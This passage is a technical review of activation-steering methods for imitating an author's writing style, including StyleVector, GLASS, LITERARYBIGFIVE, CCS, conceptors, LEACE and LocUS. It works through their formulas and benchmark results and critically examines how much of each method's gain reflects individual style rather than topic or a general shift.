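Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested StyleVector on LaMP and LongLaMP, two collections of personal writing tasks. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares, in order, with the user's own text. The retrieval baseline puts past texts into the prompt, and the fine-tuning baseline trains one adapter per user.

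| Task | Unsteered | Retrieval (better of two) | Fine-tuning | StyleVector | Gain over unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 0.2056 | 0.2035 | 0.2038 | 0.2060 | 0% |
| Reddit posts | 0.1299 | 0.1256 | 0.1303 | 0.1361 | 5% |
| Product reviews | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1364 | 0.1448 | 5% |
| News headlines | 0.0398 | 0.0403 | 0.0407 | 0.0411 | 3% |
| Paper titles | 0.1086 | 0.0919 | 0.1100 | 0.1366 | 26% |
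| Tweets | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2341 | 0.2827 | 13% |

StyleVector scores highest on every task, but most of the gain comes from titles and tweets. A chatbot's titles may differ from every researcher's titles in much the same way, so one vector for everybody could have produced part of the improvement.

There is some evidence that the vectors reflect individual users' habits, though fairly superficial ones. One user liked headlines with a colon and the phrase "Tips for", and the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". Zhang, Liu and colleagues had GPT rewrite this user's old headlines without colons and recomputed the vector, and the colon disappeared from the output. Users with similar vectors also shared habits such as ending headlines with "(PHOTOS)".

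### Global and local vectors

A person may write both formal emails and casual forum posts, and a single steering vector averages the two styles. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore presents GLASS, a method that uses a global vector for the user's general habits and several local vectors for different kinds of request.

GLASS computes the global vector with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of more than 100,000. It averages the feature values z over all tokens in the user's texts to get z̄, then converts this average back into a hidden-state vector, v = Wz̄ + b. Chen and colleagues argue that this separates style from content better than averaging the hidden states directly.

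The formula makes that explanation doubtful. Converting the average back gives the same result as converting every token back and then averaging, so v is the average of the hidden states as the autoencoder reconstructs them. No step removes features for topic, and GLASS doesn't subtract a neutral text here. The autoencoder's vector still did better on paper titles, with a ROUGE-L of 0.4064, against 0.3829 for the average of the original hidden states. But the two vectors differ only by the autoencoder's average reconstruction error, so the improvement must come from that error.

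To compute the local vectors, GLASS groups the user's past requests by vocabulary. Within each group, the model processes the user's real text after helpful examples by the same user, with the global vector already added. It also generates its own answer after examples by other people. The local vector is the average difference in hidden states between the user's text and the model's answer. When a new request arrives, GLASS finds the nearest group and adds that group's vector and the global vector at different layers.

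Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B with only five past texts per user. On news headlines, GLASS scored 0.1640, StyleVector 0.1524 and the unsteered model 0.1311. On paper titles, the scores were 0.4300, 0.3937 and 0.3880. StyleVector's gain on titles was about 1%, down from 26% in the original study, while its gain on headlines was 16%, up from 3%, so neither study's gains are strong evidence of how well the method works in general.

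The global vector contributes most of GLASS's gain. Without it, the scores fell to 0.1379 and 0.3895, barely above the unsteered model. On headlines, one past text worked almost as well as five (0.1583 against 0.1640). One headline shows little of a person's style, which again suggests that much of the gain is common to all users. GPT-5 also rated how well outputs matched the user on a scale from 1 to 5. GLASS averaged between 1.99 and 2.16 on the four tasks, and the unsteered model averaged about 1.1.

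### How much of the vector belongs to the author

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, measured imitation by authorship attribution, in which a classifier guesses who wrote a text. The 203 authors imitated write abstracts of machine-learning papers, a genre that leaves little room for personal style. Qwen3-4B wrote each abstract from the outline of a paper. The classifier was right for 53.2% of the real abstracts and for 31.0% of those the model wrote without steering, the latter because authors tend to keep to their topics.

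Author vectors, each built from three abstracts in much the same way as StyleVector's, raised this to 34.5%, or seven more correct guesses out of 203. Plain fine-tuning reached 49.8%, but a judge model chose the fine-tuned model's abstracts over the authors' real ones 38.1% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the steered abstracts.

Popp and colleagues also trained a network to predict an author's vector directly from three abstracts. Steering with the predicted vectors gave an accuracy of 35.0%, with one more abstract correct than with the computed vectors. The two kinds of vector were almost perpendicular, with average cosines between −0.03 and −0.05, so they conclude that steering towards an author's style does not require one particular direction. Both kinds may instead mostly move the model away from its default prose and towards abstracts written by people, in different directions.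 Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control for such a general shift. Steering each abstract with another author's vector would provide one.

### LITERARYBIGFIVE: five shared axes

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, build the general shift into their method. They define five axes through anchor books:

- classicism: *The Rambler* by Samuel Johnson and *The Spectator* by Addison and Steele;
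- ornateness: Thomas Carlyle's *Sartor Resartus* and Walter Pater's *The Renaissance*;
- narrativity: *Robinson Crusoe* and *The Call of the Wild*;
- emotionality: two novels each by Virginia Woolf and D. H. Lawrence;
- analyticity: Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* and T. S. Eliot's *The Sacred Wood*.

GPT-4 rewrote 1,322 passages from these books in neutral English. The model reads each neutral passage twice, once followed by the original and once followed by the neutral passage again. The raw axis rₖ is the difference between the two hidden states at the last token, averaged over all passages for axis k.

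The prompt told GPT-4 to remove all five traits from every passage. The raw narrativity axis therefore contains everything that separates Defoe and London from plain English, including Defoe's eighteenth-century vocabulary. Unsurprisingly, the five raw axes are nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.87. Zhang, Gao and colleagues apply SVD to the five axes, take the top direction o as a general shift from neutral to literary prose, and subtract each axis's projection onto it:

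ρₖvₖ = rₖ − (o·rₖ)o

Here vₖ is the refined axis, scaled to length 1, and ρₖ is the length that remained after the subtraction.

To locate a new book, the method takes ten passages, scales the hidden state at the last token of each to length 1, and averages the dot products with vₖ. This gives the target coordinate tₖ. At every token the model writes, the method computes the current coordinate cₖ in the same way and edits the hidden state:

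h′ = h + λ[ρ₁(t₁ − c₁)v₁ + … + ρ₅(t₅ − c₅)v₅ + ρₒ(tₒ − cₒ)o]

The last term does the same for the shared direction. The edit applies at layers 20, 24 and 28 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with λ = 1.

Unlike DRESS's per-token factor, t − c grows with the distance to the target, and reversing vₖ doesn't change the edit. But ignoring the overlap between axes, each edit closes only a fraction ρₖ/‖h‖ of the gap. For example, if h has length 50, ρₖ is 5, tₖ = 0.10 and cₖ = 0.02, reaching the target would take a shift of about 0.08 × 50 = 4, whereas the formula adds 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, a tenth of that.

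### Five axes in four dimensions

Removing the shared direction makes the five coordinates depend on one another. For example, if there are two raw axes, (4, 1) and (4, −1), their shared direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). These are opposites, so any text that scores 0.3 on one axis must score −0.3 on the other.

With five axes, the shared direction lies in the span of the raw axes, and every refined axis is perpendicular to it. The refined axes therefore span at most four dimensions. SVD also yields weights w₁, …, w₅ for which w₁r₁ + … + w₅r₅ is a multiple of o. Subtracting the projection onto o from this sum leaves nothing, so

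w₁ρ₁v₁ + … + w₅ρ₅v₅ = 0

The same weighted sum of a text's coordinates is therefore also zero, so any four coordinates determine the fifth. Because the raw axes all point in similar directions, the weights all have the same sign, so no text can score above zero on every axis.

The published scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 representing a coordinate of zero. Because they are averages over three layers with different weights, the constraint holds only approximately. In the table below, individual scores range from 9.5 to 81.4, but the mean of each book's five scores stays between 44.7 and 53.9.

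| Book | Classicism | Emotionality | Analyticity | Narrativity | Ornateness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon, *The Essays* (1597–1625) | 68.3 | 9.5 | 33.6 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 48.6 |
| Burke, *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) | 75.7 | 12.1 | 25.7 | 49.4 | 60.4 | 44.7 |
| Austen, *Pride and Prejudice* (1813) | 66.6 | 30.3 | 38.9 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| Newman, *Apologia Pro Vita Sua* (1864) | 51.9 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 66.0 | 45.2 |
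| Stevenson, *Kidnapped* (1886) | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.9 | 61.9 | 59.8 | 48.9 |
| Faulkner, *The Sound and the Fury* (1929) | 23.9 | 81.4 | 53.8 | 44.2 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| Christie, *Murder on the Orient Express* (1934) | 31.3 | 57.4 | 61.5 | 34.0 | 62.8 | 49.4 |
| Orwell, *1984* (1949) | 30.3 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 38.5 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Hemingway, *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) | 24.0 | 81.1 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
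| Ishiguro, *Never Let Me Go* (2005) | 24.3 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 49.6 | 48.7 | 53.9 |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues present the refined axes as disentangled because the average absolute cosine between them fell from 0.87 to 0.27. But five vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of exactly −0.25. A value near 0.27 is therefore expected if the five groups of books had nothing in common except the shared direction, and it also means that raising one coordinate tends to lower the others.

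The edit as a whole loses no dimension, since it also moves hidden states along o. This probably explains why the subtraction has so little effect on the output. GPT-4 gave the rewrites an overall score of 68.8 out of 100 with the raw axes, compared with 69.6 with the full method. Replacing the gap t − c with a fixed strength lowered the score more, to 66.6.

### Results and literary judgement

The test uses 590 passages from Burke, Orwell, Stevenson and Austen. The model rewrites GPT-4's neutral version of each passage, and the result is compared with the original. LITERARYBIGFIVE had the highest ROUGE-L on all four books, by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 100. GPT-4 rated its closeness to the author's style at 57.7 on average, compared with 55.6 for Mean-Centring, 55.1 for RepE and 54.6 for an adapter. Two human annotators gave it a larger lead, rating it 59.3 and both Mean-Centring and RepE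 54.2.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained these baselines on the pooled anchor books, without information about the target author, so Mean-Centring adds the same vector whether the target is Burke or Orwell. Only the few-shot prompt and ICV used passages by the target author, three each. The comparison therefore does not test whether shared axes work better than a vector made from the author's own ten passages. A vector for literary prose in general comes within about two points of LITERARYBIGFIVE on GPT-4's scale. The comparison also omits the unedited model, even though a neutral paraphrase would share many words with the original.

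The published examples do not always support the ratings. For one sentence from *1984*, the excerpts from LITERARYBIGFIVE and RepE are identical, but the commentary praises the first for keeping Orwell's rhythm and faults the second for producing a mechanical list.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues also report that the coordinates agree with "literary consensus", with an average correlation of 0.96. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, rather than human critics, supplied this consensus by scoring each book on the five traits, given its title and author. The comparison covers four books, so each axis has only four data points. The correlations for individual axes, computed from the published scores, are above 0.98 for classicism, emotionality and analyticity, but 0.91 for ornateness and 0.80 for narrativity.

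### What a new author costs

| Method | Material from the author | Preparation | Stored per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, one adapter each | All past texts | 62–132 seconds of training | 17 MB |
| StyleVector | All past texts and their requests | A neutral reply to each request, then 12–27 seconds | One vector, about 0.01 MB |
| GLASS | Five past texts and their requests | About 30 seconds | One global vector and a few local ones |
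| Predicted vectors (Popp and colleagues) | Three texts | One pass through a trained network | Nothing |
| LITERARYBIGFIVE | Ten passages | Ten passes through the model | 18 numbers |

LITERARYBIGFIVE needs neutral rewrites only for the anchor books. A new author adds six coordinates at each of three layers, and the constraint leaves five of the six independent. A disadvantage is that two authors with the same coordinates receive the same edit, however different their sentences are. Hemingway and Faulkner, often considered opposites in prose style, are within 1.2 points of each other on classicism, emotionality and narrativity. A StyleVector has 4,096 entries and can in principle record any habit that shows up in the hidden states.

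### Do the names explain the edit?

If an axis is interpretable, a reader should be able to predict from its name which texts score high on it and what changes when one moves along it. The scores in the table of books raise doubts about the first prediction. Bacon's *Essays* score as more narrative than either *Kidnapped* or a Christie murder mystery, and *The Old Man and the Sea* scores as almost twice as analytic as the *Essays*. Zhang, Gao and colleagues attribute Bacon's narrative score to the explicit logical steps through which his prose advances, but that is close to their definition of analyticity.

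Publication dates fit the scores better. On both analyticity and emotionality, all five books from 1929 or later score above 50, and all five earlier ones score below 45. The anchor books for these two axes were all published between 1912 and 1927. Ten books are too few to be sure, but the two axes may largely measure whether prose sounds modern.

For the second test, Zhang, Gao and colleagues changed one coordinate at a time on 40 passages. They published selected examples instead of ratings. Raising classicism turned "caused resentment towards the throne" into "brought an odium on the throne", which they cite as a shift to archaic vocabulary. In their fuller set of outputs, the model also wrote "odium" when they lowered classicism. The phrase is Burke's own, so the edit may have helped the model recall a famous text from its training data, which would not be possible for an unpublished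 writer's work.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, 2026) tried to isolate the named aspects before computing directions. They used a language model to rewrite a sample of the target author's work to reverse only one aspect, such as tone. GPT-4.1 then judged which aspect had changed most. It was the intended one in 98.5% of rewrites for vocabulary and 93.5% for tone, but in only 50.5% for figurative language and 25.5% for structure. A direction computed from the "structure" rewrites therefore mostly reflects other changes.

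Tran and colleagues' full method merges four aspect directions. On development data from Reddit, it scored 0.485 on a measure of stylistic similarity, while figurative language alone scored 0.463 and a single vector like StyleVector's scored 0.055. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from contrasting the author with an opposite style, and little from having several named aspects. On the Reddit test set, the advantage over the single vector was smaller, at 0.676 against 0.552 with Llama and 0.678 against 0.655 with Qwen. Tran and colleagues also removed the component that the aspect directions share and found that 60% of the remaining pairs pointed away from each other. They interpret this as conflict between aspects, but as with the five axes, removing a shared direction makes many pairs point away from each other whatever the aspects are.

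Methods that don't use hidden states can provide evidence for the style attributes they name. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) has a language model fill in a fixed list of style attributes for a writer and support each one with quotations from the writer's work. A reader can check those quotations and disagree with them, whereas a narrativity score of 67.8 for Bacon comes with no sentences to check.

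## Choosing a subspace that leaves out topic and other confounds

The difference between the average hidden states of H. G. Wells's passages and other authors' passages mixes style with topic. More passages of the same kind cannot separate the two, for the reason given in section 1. Separating them requires another source of information, and researchers have tried other classes of text, labels for the confound, the model's vocabulary, and training objectives.

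### Contrasting the target with other classes

A topic usually appears in several classes of text, so it causes variation in all of them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) uses this to distinguish confounds from the target attribute. Its method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs texts from several classes, such as texts expressing different emotions.

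Let g be the average of all the class averages, and let δ be the target class's average minus g. CCS measures the scatter of each class c around g:

S_c = average of (h − g)(h − g)ᵀ over the texts in class c

For a direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the average squared coordinate of the class along w. CCS then computes

A = S_t − r S̄

where S_t is the scatter of the target class, S̄ is the average scatter of the other classes, and the weight r sets how strongly their variation counts against a direction. The k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the perpendicular directions along which the target's scatter most exceeds r times that of the others. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix W, the steering vector is the projection of the shift onto their span:

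v = WWᵀδ

During generation, CCS rescales v to a chosen fraction of each hidden state's length and adds it to every token at one layer.

As an example, suppose the first axis stands for the attribute and the second for topic, and δ = (2, 1), so the plain shift has a topic component. Let S_t = [5 2; 2 5] and S̄ = [2 2; 2 9], with semicolons separating rows. With r = 1, A = [3 0; 0 −4], and its leading eigenvector is (1, 0). With k = 1, the steering vector is (2, 0), which has no topic component because the other classes vary more along the topic axis than the target does.

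Now suppose the other classes rarely mention the topic, so that S̄ = [2 0.5; 0.5 1]. The leading eigenvector becomes roughly (0.58, 0.81) and the steering vector (1.2, 1.6), so the projection has weakened the attribute and strengthened the topic. The same applies to Wells, because few other authors write about time machines, and CCS would therefore treat time machines as part of what sets Wells apart.

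### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a steered model has to incorporate a given concept into its answers. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

With the skewed data, the plain shift δ had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.071 and scored 0.543, which is 88% of its score with balanced data. Deleting the planted direction from δ by hand gave a score of 0.583, but this requires topic labels, which CCS does not use.

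In this test, the other classes presumably kept a broader mix of topics. If all classes had shared the same skew, subtracting g would have cancelled it and δ would not have pointed towards the topic. The result therefore supports CCS for topics that other classes share, but not for subjects that only one author writes about.

### Twelve comparisons and a human study

Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models and four benchmarks: AxBench, TruthfulQA, and one each for the Big Five personality traits and emotions. CCS scored highest of the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of truthful answers times the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100. Trait and emotion scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

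| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| RepE | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Main components of the target | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Angular Steering | 82.1 | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
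| Spectral editing | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| CCS, same settings throughout | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned for each concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting the model to include the concept still works better than CCS on AxBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 0.97 and CCS scored 0.78, and the gap on Gemma is the same size. CCS did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks with every model.

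Part of CCS's lead comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, while most of the other methods have only a strength to adjust. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, CCS still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations. But on AxBench, tuning for each concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points, roughly half of CCS's lead over the best alternative.

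The tuning also casts some doubt on the role of the contrast. For 7 of the 36 pairings of a model with a trait or emotion, the best value of r was 0, which removes the other classes from A. In those cases, CCS projects δ onto the main directions of the target's own scatter. On AxBench the projection helped every model, adding 0.28 to 0.36 points to an ordinary difference of means but only 0.17 to 0.19 to δ, so measuring the shift from the average of many classes already removes some confounds. Five to ten other classes gave most of the benefit.

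Twenty-three people rated 296 AxBench answers without knowing which method had produced them. Both they and the judge model gave CCS a combined score of 1.01 out of 2, and neither gave the runner-up, Linear-AcT, more than 0.66. CCS won 58–67% of the pairwise comparisons with each of the other methods. It scored higher on how fully the concept appeared, but somewhat lower on fluency and relevance. However, 202 of the answers had only one rater, and when several people rated the same answer, they agreed exactly about the concept 54.8% of the time. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual ratings.

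Xenos and colleagues also held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with a difference of means.

None of these tests involves an author. Many AxBench concepts, such as fishing, islands and dog training, are themselves topics, so a high score means that a method can insert subject matter. In one sample, the question is about quarterly profits, the target concept is accountability, and the CCS answer explains the percentages as "the accountability of each quarter's actions". That counts as a success on AxBench, but it would be a content error in style imitation. CCS also has a large lead on emotions, which are closer to style.

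### Spectral editing and conceptors

*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already used negative examples as well as positive ones. Its method projects hidden states onto directions that covary strongly with the positive examples, such as truthful answers, and weakly with the negative ones. Unlike CCS, it projects the hidden states themselves. It barely changed the output in the comparison by Xenos and colleagues, though Qiu and colleagues designed it to improve truthfulness and reduce bias, not to insert concepts.

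A conceptor is a softer kind of projection. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, average hhᵀ over texts linked to a concept to get a matrix R, and compute

C = R(R + cI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and c is a positive constant. Along a principal direction of R with average squared coordinate σ, C multiplies a hidden state by σ/(σ + c). If c = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with σ = 0.25 keeps 20%. The gentler of their two edits blends the result with the original, h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh.

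The conceptor edit led to runaway output, meaning answers that averaged more than twice the usual length, in 13% of its settings. The figure was 30% for adding a difference of means and 58% for adding the average activation, a weak baseline because it involves no contrast. On 500 new prompts for Gemma-2-2B, the conceptor moved sentiment in the intended direction 68% of the time, compared with 56% for each baseline. The rate was only 53% for political leaning and 54% for depression.

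A conceptor does not remove confounds by itself. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues count it as a strength that a conceptor keeps stylistic and co-occurring dimensions that a single vector loses. In their analysis of 200 sentences per concept, the conceptor's multipliers added up to between 188.7 and 198.3 out of a possible 200, so at that setting it kept nearly every direction in which the sentences varied, whatever the direction's meaning.

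However, conceptors can be combined. The negation of a conceptor C is I − C, which suppresses whatever C keeps, and (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹ keeps what C₁ and C₂ share. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used the two formulas together to steer a model towards the topic of abortion while suppressing LGBTQ rights, whose subspace overlaps with that of abortion by about half. In multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of the option about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22. One could combine a conceptor for Wells with the negation of a conceptor for other people's science fiction in the same way, but this would also suppress any style that Wells shares with them.

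### Erasing a labelled confound

If someone has labelled each passage by topic, one can remove the topic from the hidden states before looking for the author. *LEACE* (2023) gives the smallest edit that does this for linear classifiers. For a hidden state x with average μ, the formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions that covary with the labels after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With only two labels, such as science fiction and everything else, the formula reduces to

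x′ = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states.

LEACE and the deflation described in section 1 both move x along d, but by different amounts. For example, if μ = 0, d = (1, 0) and Σ = [2 1; 1 1], deflation turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), while LEACE turns it into (x₂, x₂). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, whose mean does not depend on the label. The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for deflation.

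After the edit, both classes have the same average hidden state. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the label with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average hidden state, so equal averages give both classes the same average score. Variation around that score cannot reduce the expected loss when the loss is convex, so always guessing the average score does at least as well.

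The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers on the data used to fit the edit. A language model is itself nonlinear, so it may still be able to use topic information that remains after the edit, and its later layers may recompute the topic from other tokens. *LEACE* therefore includes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn and fits each edit to the hidden states produced by the earlier edits.

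Using concept scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model relies on this information. An older eraser with the same linear guarantee raised the loss to 3.24 because it disturbed other features more. Using the loss after erasure to judge how much a model relied on an attribute can therefore give too high an estimate.

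### What remains readable within groups

Two groups can have the same average across a whole collection but different averages within parts of it. An experiment on short biographies in *LEACE* hints at this. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors across the whole collection.

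He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. In terms of authorship, let q be the share of passages by Wells, and let z be 1 for science fiction and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The subscript 1 refers to Wells and 0 to the other authors. Within each group, c is the covariance between hidden state and topic, ρ is the share of science fiction, and μ is the average hidden state. LEACE makes the left side zero. If Wells writes more science fiction than the others and the two groups' average hidden states still differ, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. A linear classifier can then still detect topic within Wells's passages, the other authors' passages, or both.

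Erasing topic can also erase much of the information about authorship when the two are correlated. Suppose Wells wrote half the passages, and science fiction makes up 90% of his passages and 10% of the rest. Suppose also that, along some direction, his passages lie 10 units higher than others on the same subject. Science fiction then lies 8 units higher on average than other subjects, only because most of it is by Wells. To cancel this difference, an eraser that treats Wells's passages and the rest alike must place science fiction 8 units lower than other subjects within each group. A typical passage by Wells, which is science fiction, is then only 2 units above a typical passage by someone else, which is not.

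He and colleagues measured both effects in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They used AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Here is what they found with vectors from the image model RAD-DINO:

| Measure | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
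|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE, a task-conditional version of LEACE, uses the same formula, but P projects onto the whitened c₀ and c₁ instead of the whitened Cov(h, z). The edit removes differences in the attribute within each diagnosis and leaves any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost, with similar leakage, but neither method stopped nonlinear attackers.

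The theorem applies to both language model hidden states and vectors from images, but the size of the effect may differ because it depends on how strongly the task and the confound are associated. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, TC-LEACE's average advantage was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

For authorship, TC-LEACE also requires each author to have written both on and off the topic, because otherwise it can't estimate the difference within that author's writing. He and colleagues had only about 100 training images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and a linear attacker did slightly better in that group after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. An author who wrote about only one subject would be an even harder case.

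### Reading the subspace off the vocabulary

One can also recognise a confound by the words closest to a direction. A language model's final matrix has one column per token, and the dot product of the final hidden state with a column gives that token's score. Each token therefore has a direction in the hidden-state space. Xenos and colleagues compared these directions with steering vectors for date-related programming. The words closest to the difference of means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those closest to CCS's vector included "datetime".

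Tallini and colleagues use the word directions to build the subspace. Their method, LocUS, has four steps:

1. Collect a dictionary of words linked to the property. In the experiments, the program derives it from the contrasting texts.
2. For each attention head, find the 50 dictionary words whose directions together best reconstruct the head's outputs, and compute the share of the outputs' squared length that they explain. Keep the heads whose share lies more than two standard deviations above the mean.
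3. Translate the word directions into the space of the head's short vector. For a word with direction u, the result is QₕᵀDu, where Qₕ is the head's output matrix and D approximates the model's final rescaling. Choose 20 of these directions, and project the head's difference of means onto their span.
4. Add the projected vector, times a strength, to the head's activations during generation.

In the smaller models, this selects between 32 and 49 of about 1,000 heads. LocUS makes large changes to these heads because it scales the whole edit up to about the size of an ordinary difference of means applied at every layer.

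In the table below, lower scores mean more effective steering. Toxicity and positive sentiment are rates, sycophancy is a judge model's rating from 0 to 100, and the last three columns give perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Property and model | Unsteered | Difference of means | LocUS | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, difference of means | Perplexity, LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
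| Toxicity, DeepSeek-7B | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Toxicity, Llama-8B | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Positive sentiment, Mistral-7B | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.009 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| Positive sentiment, DeepSeek-7B | 0.658 | 0.365 | 0.007 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Positive sentiment, Llama-8B | 0.675 | 0.318 | 0.119 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
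| Sycophancy, DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.4 |

LocUS nearly eliminated positive film reviews on Mistral-7B, but perplexity rose from 6.8 to 11.6. Tallini and colleagues' rule for setting the strength allowed this increase. They chose the strength with the lowest target score, provided that perplexity at most doubled and the score on a general knowledge test stayed within 1% of the original. As strength increases, difference-of-means steering tends to lose knowledge, whereas LocUS loses fluency, so a different limit constrains each method. On Llama-8B, LocUS made sycophancy slightly worse, and no other method reduced it by as much as one point.

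The choice of heads explains most of the improvement over a difference of means. Projecting onto the word directions of the vocabulary subspace helps in some cases and hurts in others. In four of the nine cases, the same heads gave a lower score without the projection. For example, the toxicity rate on Mistral-7B was 0.003 without it and 0.020 with it. On DeepSeek, however, the projection reduced sycophancy from 31.5 to 14.9.

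The subspace also does not exclude topic automatically. For film reviews on DeepSeek-7B, the leading words for the best-explained head are "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series". These describe the subject of the reviews, not the reviewer's opinion, and even for this head the dictionary words explain only 11% of the output. LocUS has the advantage that a person can see such words and delete them. Tallini and colleagues suggest deleting demographic terms from a toxicity dictionary, but they have not tested how well this works.

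LocUS assumes that the property shows in word choice, as the paper acknowledges. Shakespeare's "thou" and "hath" fit that assumption, and topic words such as "king" and "crown" could be removed from the dictionary. But the output matrix has no columns for sentence length or word order, so LocUS could capture little of a style defined mostly by long, winding clauses.

### Learning the subspace by gradient descent

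The remaining option is to let training find the subspace. *ReFT* (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LoReFT, which replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1, so Rh gives the coordinates of h in an r-dimensional subspace. The edit sets these coordinates to Wh + b. Gradient descent adjusts R, W and b on examples of the desired output while the model's own weights stay frozen.

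If W is zero, this is the third edit from section 1, which sets a coordinate to a fixed target. If W is nonzero, the target depends on the hidden state. Take h = (2, 1, 5), R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = (0, 0, 0.4) and b = 1. The old coordinate is 2 and the new one is 0.4 × 5 + 1 = 3, so h′ = (2.6, 1.8, 5). If the last entry of h were 10, the new coordinate would be 5.

Topic can influence the edit through W, even if the subspace itself contains no topic. In the example, the last entry lies outside the subspace but still determines the new coordinate. *HEFT* (2025) prints a different formula, with W(Rh) + b in place of Wh + b. With that formula, the new coordinates depend only on the old ones, so topic information outside the subspace would not affect them.

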